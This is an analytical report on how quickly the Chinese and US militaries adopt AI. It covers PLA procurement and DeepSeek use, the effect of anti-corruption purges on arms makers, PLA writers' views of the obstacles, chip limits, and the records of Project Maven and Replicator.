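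Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small, and many contracts required the supplier to finish within three to six months of signing. The researchers think the PLA is testing many ideas cheaply, with low expectations for each one, and publishes unusually specific requests to attract companies outside the defence industry. But many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out new firms.

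### Why a request is not a fielded system

The three-to-six-month deadline is how long a supplier has to complete a project, though a headline could easily report it as the time China needs to field military AI. It excludes the time the PLA takes to write the request and the time units take to begin using the result. Suppose a unit asks for software that translates English technical papers and gives the supplier four months. The PLA might receive no acceptable bid, or the supplier might deliver a program that fails its tests. If the program passes, the unit still has to connect it to a secure network, train its staff and persuade them to use it.

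The ratio of 2,857 awards to 9,000 requests, about 32%, also does not measure how often a request leads to a contract. The requests include early notices of purchases the PLA plans to make, so one project may appear several times. The PLA does not publish every award, and some contracts from early 2023 answered requests from 2022.

Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests produced workable systems that the PLA adopted, and they have no information about how well the systems performed. Other researchers cannot easily check their reading because the documents are no longer online and the paper does not cite them individually.

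A published request shows that someone in the PLA had a need and probably a budget. Thousands of requests together show what kinds of AI the PLA is exploring.

### Language models in the PLA

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, releases models whose weights anyone can download. A military contractor can therefore install a DeepSeek model on a closed network without buying anything from the company. PLA units began asking for such systems within months after DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025.

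McFaul and Bresnick describe several PLA requests involving civilian AI in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that could work with DeepSeek and other large models. In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, answering questions, drafting documents and analysing flight paths. A third request concerned control of a group of unmanned vehicles. In October 2024 the PLA also sought models from Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, for a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which reports on an investigation by two US House committees.

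McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is "deploying those models for military use cases". But their examples are mostly requests, and they also write that the records do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. The records support this more cautious statement. The House committees had access to classified briefings but did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek, according to IANS.

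The number of notices is also uncertain. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau (2025) found dozens of purchasing documents that named DeepSeek over six months. Reuters counted about a dozen such tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025 (Taiwan News, 2025) and was unable to verify all the tenders that Jamestown saw (Taipei Times, 2025). The same project may also appear more than once. The House investigators cite a notice dated 10 July for a cyber range using DeepSeek that would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", the same phrases that McFaul and Bresnick quote from the Anhui request in March.

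Beyond the notices, Cheung and Lau report that some pilots of DeepSeek systems are under way. A senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which belongs to a state-owned aircraft maker, said publicly that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. This is use by engineers in the defence industry rather than by a combat unit. Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent". They describe police use of DeepSeek as similarly limited, with most applications still pilots and officers mainly using the model for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

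Chinese military researchers have doubts about putting these models near combat. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy who think R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles. V3 suits them better, but it reasons less well and sometimes gives unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluations found that response times varied and that the tests had used too few examples to be reliable. These criticisms suggest that at least some PLA researchers are testing the models seriously.

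Other evidence concerns research or probable purchases. In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025), of the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA has designed intelligence tools based on generative AI and has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems. This technique, called distillation, lets researchers build a small specialised model without the computing power needed to train a leading one. A paper describing such a model shows progress in a laboratory, but the model may never reach a military unit.

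Private firms have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek systems, according to Cheung and Lau. They suggest this may be because private companies respond faster than state-owned ones. Sun adds that when the underlying model is free, firms compete on how quickly they can adapt it for a customer. One of the biggest winners was Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-person company from a coal-mining region. It sells computing hardware based mainly on Huawei chips.

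In February 2026 the PLA barred 100 Trust from all military procurement for a year for submitting false materials in a bid. Sun argues that strong demand and weak checking tempt small firms to exaggerate what they can do. The ban shows that the PLA catches some false bids, but not how many it misses. Because bids can be false, the number of contracts is a poor measure of capability. Sun would rather have analysts track repeat awards, hiring for defence work and verified deliveries.

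### Evidence of actual use

The available evidence falls into four grades, depending on whether it shows a system being requested, tested, displayed or fielded. A contract without proof of delivery counts as a request, because it adds only the supplier's promise to deliver.

The strongest example of fielding that McFaul and colleagues describe is the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone. Sichuan Tengden, a nontraditional vendor founded in 2016 by a former deputy chief engineer of a state-owned aircraft design institute, sold it to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. It is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. But the case is better evidence that private companies' drones have reached the PLA than that advanced AI has, because McFaul and colleagues do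 not describe how much of the TB-001's flying or target recognition is autonomous.

Beijing Magicode, another vendor in the dataset, advertises that several branches of the PLA use its AI-enabled combat simulations for training and war games. The company's advertising is the only evidence for this. If the claim is true, this is another case of fielding, in a task where mistakes do much less harm than in battle.

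Armed robot dogs have appeared in PLA drills, and the PLA has issued a tender for robot dogs that could scout in packs, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone had fulfilled it, according to the Taipei Times. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. That was about a month after DeepSeek became famous, which is fast for a demonstration. But Norinco could have added the language model to a vehicle that already worked, so the date is weak evidence of how long the whole system took to develop.

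China's September 2025 parade included autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. For decision-support systems, the best public evidence is still procurement requests and contracts, including a contract won by iFlytek Digital. According to Sun, researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a DeepSeek system needed only 48 seconds to work through 10,000 battlefield scenarios, while by their estimate human planners would need 48 hours. These times do not show whether the assessments were correct or useful to a commander.

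| System | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek for document work and flight-path analysis | A unit asked for it in August 2025 | Request |
| DeepSeek for cyber training | Purchasing notices from 2025 | Request |
| DeepSeek in other military settings | Pilots that Cheung and Lau report | Test |
| Decision-support software | Requests, contracts and university trials | Request, with some research tests |
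| Robot dogs | Armed models in drills; packs only in a tender | Test |
| Norinco P60 vehicle | Public unveiling | Display |
| Autonomous aircraft that accompany jets | September 2025 parade | Display |
| Combat simulations for training | Supplier's advertising | Fielding claimed |
| TB-001 drone | Missions around Japan and Taiwan | Fielding, but with unknown AI content |

The table covers only what is public. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reported that China treats how widely it has deployed these systems as a state secret. The PLA may use language models widely for paperwork without outsiders noticing, because a program on an office network is harder for them to detect than a drone near Taiwan. The public evidence shows broad experimentation and some use, mainly away from combat, but not how far any of these systems has spread through the force.

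### Did military-civil fusion widen the supplier base?

The large number of private suppliers would support the case for central direction if military-civil fusion had brought them in, but McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether it did. Two facts suggest the policy helped. China has introduced reforms since 2013 that encourage private firms to enter defence work, and 73 of the nontraditional vendors in the study began business between 2015 and 2017, around the time Xi made fusion a national strategy.

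But Chinese civilian technology was growing quickly in the same years, so many of these firms might exist without the policy. A company's founding date also does not show when it began selling to the military. Several older vendors now market AI products simply because they see a growing business. CSET's 2021 study found that private firms already made up most AI suppliers in 2020, but neither study provides a comparable count from before 2015, so it is unclear how much the supplier base changed after Xi's decision.

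The pattern across products also casts doubt on the policy's effect. State-owned enterprises are still protected from competition for most major weapons, as McFaul and colleagues point out, while private firms do well in AI. If the policy were the main cause, private suppliers should have gained ground in missiles and warships as well. Civilian companies may be winning AI contracts mostly because they have skills that the old arms makers lack. Or the policy may have worked first where entry was easiest, since a small firm can write translation software but cannot build a destroyer.

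Even if the policy did cause the change, it would be an odd example of centralized allocation, since one of its aims was more competition. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai's 2021 paper for CNAS supports this reading, as it found a patchwork of local efforts instead of a single design. A PLA unit that publishes a request and chooses among private bidders acts more like a buyer in a pluralistic system than like a ministry that assigns work to a state factory.

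The state still directs some of the resources these suppliers depend on. Tengden received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. CSET found in 2021 that many private suppliers had benefited from equipment, staff, information or money that the state provided directly or indirectly. Sun argues that American chip limits have made private firms more dependent on computing power that the Chinese government controls. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that leading Chinese AI developers are losing heavily on their models, and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing are helping to sustain them. The committee wants Washington to act against these companies, so it has a reason to stress their ties to the state, but the support it describes would be a plausible way for central policy to help the PLA indirectly.

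Only five of the 338 repeat winners are headquartered in Zhejiang, although the province is home to both DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. This suggests that the two companies' technology reaches the PLA mainly through other firms that adapt freely available models. In this case, the developer's choice to publish its model weights matters more than any order to share them with the military. A foreign army could download the same files, so any advantage for China would have to come from how quickly its contractors and units put the models to use.

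A better test of the policy would compare places or products that fusion reforms reached at different times. If private bidders became more common soon after a province carried out a reform, but not in similar provinces that had not yet done so, the reform probably contributed to the rise. Researchers would need award records from before 2015 onward and the date of each local reform. They would also need to follow the contracts through delivery, because more bidders does not mean that units received useful systems any sooner. CSET's published raw data on the 2020 contracts could be a starting point. But the PLA's requests from 2023 and 2024 have since disappeared from the web, and Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registration databases, so later years may become harder to compare.

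## What slows the Chinese military despite central control?

Any central orders that speed up military AI start in the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body through which Xi Jinping commands the PLA. The October 2022 party congress put six officers on the commission alongside Xi, its chairman. By the end of January 2026, five of them had come under investigation for corruption or breaches of discipline.

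| Officer | Post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Lost his post in October 2023 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Lost his duties in November 2024 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Vanished from public view in March 2025; lost party membership that October |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Came under investigation in January 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Came under investigation in January 2026 |
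| Zhang Shengmin | Head of anti-corruption work | Rose to vice-chairman in October 2025 |

The fall of Zhang Youxia, China's top general, was the most dramatic step in the campaign, according to *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Zhang's fall also further isolates Xi from military advice, according to *Corruption in the People's Liberation Army*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. By July 2026 Beijing had named no replacements for the five. Saunders and King (2026), in *From Pandemic to Purges*, expect them by the party congress in autumn 2027.

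The purges also reached the offices that buy weapons. The procurement scandal began in July 2023 in the Equipment Development Department, which procures and assesses weapons for the whole PLA. *No One Left Behind*, from the newsletter Eye on China, notes that three successive heads of the department, Zhang Youxia, Li Shangfu and Xu Xueqiang, have been purged.

The state-owned makers of tanks, missiles, aircraft and jet engines have all lost current or former bosses. A vice-president of CETC, the state's military electronics company, took bribes and benefits worth 289 million yuan ($40.5 million), according to *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. In March 2026, specialists in radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance also disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Engineering's list of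 members, according to *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026).

### Arms sales fell in 2024 and partly recovered in 2025

The best public measure of the damage is the annual ranking of the world's 100 largest arms makers by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eight Chinese companies in the ranking sold 10% less in 2024 than in 2023, after inflation. No other country's companies had as large a fall in sales, and the combined sales of all 100 grew by 5.9%.

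Nan Tian, who directs the research at SIPRI, said that corruption allegations had led to major Chinese arms contracts "being postponed or cancelled". Arms revenue fell by 31% at Norinco, which makes tanks and other land weapons, a drop equal to nearly two-thirds of the net fall in Chinese arms revenue. The government had reviewed or delayed Norinco's major contracts after removing its chairman and the head of its military division. Arms revenue fell by 16% at the rocket and missile maker CASC, largely because the state postponed military satellites and launch vehicles after CASC's president was dismissed. It fell by 10% at CETC, whose electronics are probably closest to AI.

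The eight Chinese companies' arms revenue rose by 3.2% to $98 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI figures published on 7 December 2026 and reported in the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress' *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục sau chiến dịch* (2026). Only the engine maker AECC's revenue fell, by 3.4%, which it blamed on persistent delivery delays and unsteady demand. After a 10% fall in 2024, the companies' combined revenue is still about 7% below its 2023 level. SIPRI revises its data every year, so the 2025 total can't be compared directly with the $88.3 billion published for 2024, which would imply a larger rise. The Chinese companies also grew more slowly than the whole ranking (7.7%) and Asia and Oceania (7.0%), according to Lopes da Silva's *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (2026).

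Arms makers' revenue is an imperfect measure of how many weapons the PLA received. Chinese arms makers used to charge their costs plus 5% profit, so a weapon that cost twice as much to build earned twice the profit. In 2019 the government and the Central Military Commission changed the pricing rules, and the PLA began to use more tenders and competitive negotiation. Suppliers now earn less for the same number of systems, according to Rzeczpospolita's summary of work by Lucie Béraud-Sudreau and Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). Lower exports may also have reduced revenue, because SIPRI counts foreign sales. Apart from 2020, when arms sales fell worldwide, China exported fewer weapons in 2024 than in any year since 2009, according to The Wire China (2026).

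Neither the purges nor the price cuts alone explain the 2024 fall in arms revenue well. The price cuts began in 2019 and should have lowered revenue gradually, but Norinco's arms sales fell by almost a third in the year its chairman was removed. The purges are the more likely cause of that sudden drop, and lower prices probably explain part of the longer decline at several companies.

### How one removal can stall many projects

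When investigators detain the head of an arms company, every contract that person negotiated becomes suspect. The ministry holds back new orders while it reviews those contracts. The successor did not negotiate them and has little reason to vouch for them. Officials in the buying office may have approved the same contracts, so signing anything new is risky for them personally. Subcontractors then wait for orders from the main company, and projects that need the company's satellite or engine are delayed too.

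The delay can outlast the investigation by years. If one office approves ten projects a month and ten new ones arrive each month, an investigation that stops all approvals for six months creates a backlog of 60 projects. If new staff then approve twelve a month, the backlog shrinks by only two a month and takes another 30 months to clear. If five independent offices each approve two projects a month instead, an investigation that closes one of them for six months delays only 12 projects, and the other 48 go ahead on time.

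Real systems are less rigid than this example. Xi can order officials to approve the most urgent projects first. The state shipbuilder CSSC increased its arms revenue by 8.7% in 2024, while Norinco's fell sharply. Pluralistic systems can also deliver late without a purge. The 110 F-35 fighters that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were 238 days late on average, mostly because of problems with hardware and software upgrades.

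Purges in the PLA have disrupted work that senior officers must do in person more than they have disrupted training. Saunders and King counted 86 meetings between senior PLA officers and foreign counterparts in 2024 but only 53 in 2025. The number fell because officers under investigation usually may not travel or meet foreigners. Joint exercises with other countries fell only from 29 to 25, and Saunders and King think the purges had little effect on them.

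Small AI purchases, like the exercises, may be less disrupted than the meetings. The number of public AI contracts grew in 2024 as large arms contracts stalled. A unit that buys translation software for a few hundred thousand dollars probably needs no approval from the top, but a project to link the sensors of several services probably does. According to the Taipei Times, SIPRI's Xiao Liang said schedules might slip for programmes including cyber, missiles and aerospace.

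### Could a cleaner system be faster later?

The benefits of a purge might eventually outweigh the harm. If companies can no longer win contracts through bribes, the PLA should receive better equipment and reject less of it, and lower prices would let the same budget buy more. Liang wrote for SIPRI in December 2026 that most of the big Chinese arms companies had finished replacing their managers, which lets them resume work on advanced weapons, though some of the Rocket Force's missiles could still be delayed. Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens also expect the purges to fade and revenues to grow again.

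The Equipment Development Department's record gives reason to doubt that the anti-corruption campaign will improve procurement. Xi replaced the department's head after each departure, but the successors fell as well, so new leadership did not solve the problems there. The campaign's purpose also seems to have shifted. ISDP (2026), a Swedish research institute, describes a move from punishing graft to enforcing discipline in the chain of command. Punishing bribery should improve procurement, but removing officers whose loyalty is in doubt may not.

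To settle the question, researchers would need to compare how long the PLA took to go from request to delivery before 2023 with how long it takes now. The partial recovery in sales could reflect a faster system, or it could reflect companies filling orders that officials held up in 2024.

### What PLA writers name as obstacles

New managers would still face technical problems that PLA writers discuss openly. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, published in the American journal Joint Force Quarterly, Koichiro Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, surveyed the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, published in 2023. In 132 of them, the writers discussed military uses of AI, most often to help commanders make decisions. Takagi found that these writers know AI's weaknesses well.

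Data is the obstacle that PLA writers explain in most detail. Machine learning usually needs large numbers of labelled examples, such as photographs that someone has marked "tank" or "truck". Reconnaissance produces masses of unlabelled data, some of it false because the enemy hides its tanks and plants decoys. Interference between many forces corrupts more of it. Some PLA writers conclude that methods which work for speech recognition or self-driving cars will have limits in war.

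These complaints weaken one argument for central direction, that a single authority can order every unit to pool its data. Such an order would help if the main problem were units refusing to share. But pooling data doesn't label it or identify decoys, so an army could collect all its recordings in one place and still have little usable training data.

PLA writers also worry about trust. They warn that unmanned weapons could escape control, that biased training data could cause malfunctions, and that fast machines could escalate a crisis before political leaders react. Several want a human to stay involved in decisions. They also object that language models can answer only at random about military matters missing from their training data, and that an enemy could poison that data. Some of these objections apply less now, since newer models can search documents they were not trained on.

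The writers want to go ahead anyway because they expect AI to change war itself. One article says that London once had 300,000 horses and a serious manure problem, which disappeared when cars arrived, and suggests that many problems of present-day warfare could disappear the same way. Takagi compares this hope to that of the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who believed that bombers alone could win wars. PLA Daily is an official paper, and its theorists may know little about what engineers have built, so their articles are better evidence of the PLA's worries than of its progress.

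Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defence experts had identified several technological problems that might keep China from exploiting military AI.

By 2026, integration, or making separate systems work together, had become a central theme. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of PLA-related journals, examines how the PLA wants to use AI in its kill chains, the sequences from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. For example, a satellite might spot a ship, a command post might identify it, and a missile unit might fire. AI can speed up each step, but the whole chain gains little if the satellite's data reaches the missile unit late or in a format its software cannot read.

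The PLA wants better data transmission, shared information across land, sea, air and space, and AI programs that can work together. Wang and colleagues find that many PLA decision-makers have begun to recognise that this will require overcoming major challenges, and that a connected system may give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. If a missile unit depends on a satellite, for example, jamming the link between them can disable both. A single authority should be good at setting common formats, but PLA writers in 2026 still treated integration as unfinished.

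### Training, command and combat experience

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of PLA weaknesses, takes its title from a Chinese expression for the complacency that develops in an army after decades without war. The study draws partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly.

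They found that the PLA could struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and striking targets not planned in advance. The decision-support software that PLA units have been requesting might help, but only if officers are free to act on its advice. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the party. Jones and colleagues argue that this dual command could cause disagreement in combat and limit initiative. For example, software that identified a mobile missile launcher in ten seconds would save little time if the two officers then took ten minutes to agree on a response.

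Joint operations, in which the services fight together, raise a similar problem. The PLA created standing joint commands in its reforms of the past decade, and Jones and colleagues expect these to help. They also think real cooperation will require new institutions and a change of military culture, which takes continuous effort. Leaders can set up a joint headquarters much faster than they can get officers to trust information from another service.

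Corruption affects training records as well as contracts. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and proficiency reports, invented maintenance records and poor quality control among the ways it could compromise the PLA's ability to fight. False records could also damage military AI, which PLA writers hope will predict which equipment needs repair and which units need more practice. A model trained on invented maintenance records would recommend repairs for machines that do not need them and miss those that do. Jones and colleagues also say it is unclear whether Xi is replacing purged officers with good commanders, since he may put loyalty first.

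The study is not mainly about AI, which is not among the six main weaknesses it identifies in the Chinese military. It mentions AI as one of the technologies on which China is spending heavily, and argues that equipment does not translate directly into military effectiveness. It deliberately looks for weaknesses, to balance other analyses that dwell on Chinese strengths, and acknowledges that China has improved in almost every area. Its findings mostly concern what might go wrong in a major war, which nobody can check in peacetime.

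### Computing power

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. China's own chips only partly fill the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). At that ratio, a one-month training run in Tennessee would take about 14 months at Horinger if both sites ran equally efficiently.

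China has plenty of energy, so energy is not the cause of the delay, according to Epoch AI. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same electricity. The comparison covers only two sites, so it does not measure the gap between the countries.

This gap probably affects the PLA less than Chinese AI companies. The PLA can use models that civilian companies have already trained, or distil smaller ones from them. Translating documents or recognising ships in sonar data takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train a leading model. Central control also helps, because the state can give military users priority for scarce chips.

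The chip shortage should slow routine use more than prototypes, because one demonstration vehicle needs only a few chips, while running models in thousands of units at once or simulating battles on a very large scale takes many. Some writers in PLA Daily thought that a system able to learn at the pace of battle, within minutes or seconds, would need so much computing power that only quantum computers could supply it.

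### Which limits come from central control?

A limit comes from central control if it would ease once many independent buyers, firms and overseers replaced the single authority.

| Limit | Main cause | Would a pluralistic system ease it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts stalled by purges | One authority over buyers and suppliers | Largely, since one removal would stop fewer projects |
| Dual command, promotion for loyalty | Party control of the army | Largely |
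| Bribery and false records | Secrecy and few outside checks | Partly |
| Weak joint operations | Service habits and little combat experience | Little |
| Unlabelled and deceptive data | The nature of war, and little combat experience | No |
| Too few advanced chips | Export controls and limited Chinese production | No |

Even the limits in the first two rows come more from the party's political control than from centralized resource allocation. A democracy could give one office all its AI money and still leave corruption cases to independent courts, which would not remove most of its military leadership in three years. China combines both kinds of control, so its experience cannot show how central allocation would work without the purges.

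The causes in the table also overlap. War experience would give the PLA real data and force its services to cooperate, but officers who fear blame may be slow to learn from bad news. Export controls create the chip shortage, but central planners allocate the chips and can waste them on the wrong projects. None of these sources measures how many months any of these limits has added to an AI project.

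### The build-up continued through the purges

The strongest evidence against a serious slowdown is that the PLA kept growing. SIPRI estimates that Chinese defence spending rose from $258 billion in 2020 to $314 billion in 2024, according to The Wire China. China's third aircraft carrier, the Fujian, entered service in November 2025, and a fourth is reportedly under construction. China has also deployed new hypersonic missiles and sea and air drones, the Taipei Times reports. The GJ-11 stealth drone is in service, and its naval version has taken off from and landed on an assault ship, according to Rzeczpospolita. Chinese military aircraft also flew more sorties near Taiwan each year: 4,734 in 2023, 5,107 in 2024 and 5,709 in 2025, according to figures ISDP takes from Taiwan's ruling party.

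The Pentagon's 2025 report on China found that the removals probably affect the PLA's goals for 2027, but that continued progress made it "difficult to ascertain how significant these implications have been", as quoted in NTD's *China Expels 4 Defense Executives as Anti-Corruption Purge Continues*. The IISS gave a harsher assessment in February 2026, saying that the PLA would have serious command deficiencies until it filled the vacancies, according to Devdiscourse's *China military purge taking toll on command and readiness, study finds*.

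Mass production is a Chinese strength, but it does not solve the problems that PLA writers raise about data and integration. RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary by Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and Airbus, argues that the country that can combine AI with robotics and build the result by the million would win a war of machines, and that this country is now China. But drones that cannot share what they see would still operate separately, however many China built.

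Procurement delays also take years to show up in new ships and missiles. CSSC launched the Fujian in June 2022, a year before the procurement scandal began, so its entry into service is weak evidence about decisions made since. Satellites and missiles that officials postponed in 2024 would have reached units several years later, so any gap should appear towards the end of the decade. AI software takes much less time to reach units. If the purges slowed it, the delay should already be visible in the dates when units began using it, but the PLA does not publish those dates.

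## How fast has the United States moved, and what has slowed it?

Enough of the American record is public to date most stages of adoption for at least one military AI system. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to fighting units. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's engineers trained computer-vision models, which find objects such as vehicles in images, to do the first review of the footage.

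Maven reached its first users within a year. Analysts working on the campaign against Islamic State began using its algorithms in December 2017, Gregory Allen reported that month in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, radar, satellite images and the positions of friendly forces on one map. A user can select a target the software has detected, compare the aircraft and weapons within reach, and order a strike.

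Wide use took much longer. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Claude is a large language model that lets analysts question the system in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

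| Date | Event | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First use | Under 1 year |
| May 2024 | Contract for thousands of users | 7 years |
| November 2024 | Palantir announces Claude for classified networks | 7½ years |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 users | 8 years |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 users | 9 years |

Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) cites a Pentagon official for the latest count. Together with the 2025 figure, that count implies that the number of users doubled about every seven months. Maven came into use quickly, spread slowly for years, and then spread very quickly. Horowitz had expected this kind of software to spread easily because it threatened nobody's career, but a contract for thousands of users still took seven years.

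Pentagon leaders and military units both contributed to the project. The leaders started it but moved responsibility for it between offices several times. Meanwhile, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, and Central Command was feeding it data from 179 sources by 2024. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg did not order that it become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget, until March 2026, after units had already adopted it.

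Users also had a practical reason to switch to Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October 2026. But the number of users doesn't measure how often each of them opens the program or acts on its recommendations.

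### What the Iran figures measure

The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military and has produced Maven's computer-vision models. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), the full paper behind GovAI's research summary, reports these figures. According to the official, the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after Claude was added. CSIS attributes the same fivefold gain from language models to an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

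The war with Iran in 2026 was the largest test. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the rate the official gave for computer vision alone and 7% of the 5,000 a day with Claude. At the rate with Claude, the military could have processed all 13,000 targets in under three days. Something other than processing must have set the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions, the time commanders took to decide, or the number of targets worth hitting. The war seems to have needed a capacity of 5,000 a day only briefly, if at all.

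Neither number measures results. Steckler writes that the bombing of Iran has struggled to produce favourable strategic or operational outcomes, and compares the target count to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam. A count of targets struck also includes any wrong ones. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers and is now under formal investigation, though Steckler does not say whether Maven played a part. CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of judgement, but it gives no error rates to check this against.

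It is also hard to know how much of the speed came from the software, because a military that plans a campaign in advance can prepare a long list of targets before the first day, with or without AI. An assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, quoted by CSIS, is a better guide to Maven's effect. About 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, although targeting errors in an exercise don't kill anyone.

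### Replicator

Maven grew out of one project over nine years, and Replicator was meant to spread autonomous machines similarly in two. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the department would field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insider account of the effort by Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman.

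Hicks and Sherman wanted top-down pressure because they had seen the services resist drones for years. Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, could not persuade the Air Force's leaders that drones belonged in its future and had to push for them himself. Hicks had also run a smaller effort in which senior officials cleared obstacles for selected programmes. According to the department's own figures, this brought those programmes into service two to four years sooner on average.

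But Hicks needed Congress to provide the money. The department had already sent Congress its 2024 budget, and in July 2023 the Senate's appropriators had refused to let it start new programmes freely between budgets, saying this would undermine Congress's constitutional power over spending. They also argued that passing authority down to the services had generally produced faster and sounder purchasing decisions, nearly the opposite of Hicks's premise. Her team had to find money in existing budget lines and get Congress's approval to move it. Congress included more than $200 million in the 2024 defence bill, about seven months after the announcement. The first phase cost about $1 billion over two years.

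The first systems reached units in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the launch. By November 2024 the department had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to over 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. That is fast by Pentagon standards, but the number of systems delivered stayed small. T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit, said the unit had delivered "hundreds of drones" and put thousands more on contract by the time he left in mid-2025. He told a panel that he considered this "mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025).

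Others judged Replicator against its original goal. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* reports that the department intended to field thousands of systems by summer 2025 but, according to a former official, had fielded only hundreds. The exact count is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), and Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, write that they cannot say whether Replicator met the deadline. Drones on contract do not count as fielded, so on the public evidence Replicator missed its target.

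Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy in interviews with Steckler. Because the money came through the military services, they insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee drawn from the services chose the aircraft. Most of the drones delivered were AeroVironment Switchblades, which one office managed as aircraft and another as munitions. Switchblades cost about $100,000 each. A billion dollars would buy about 10,000 of them, so price alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

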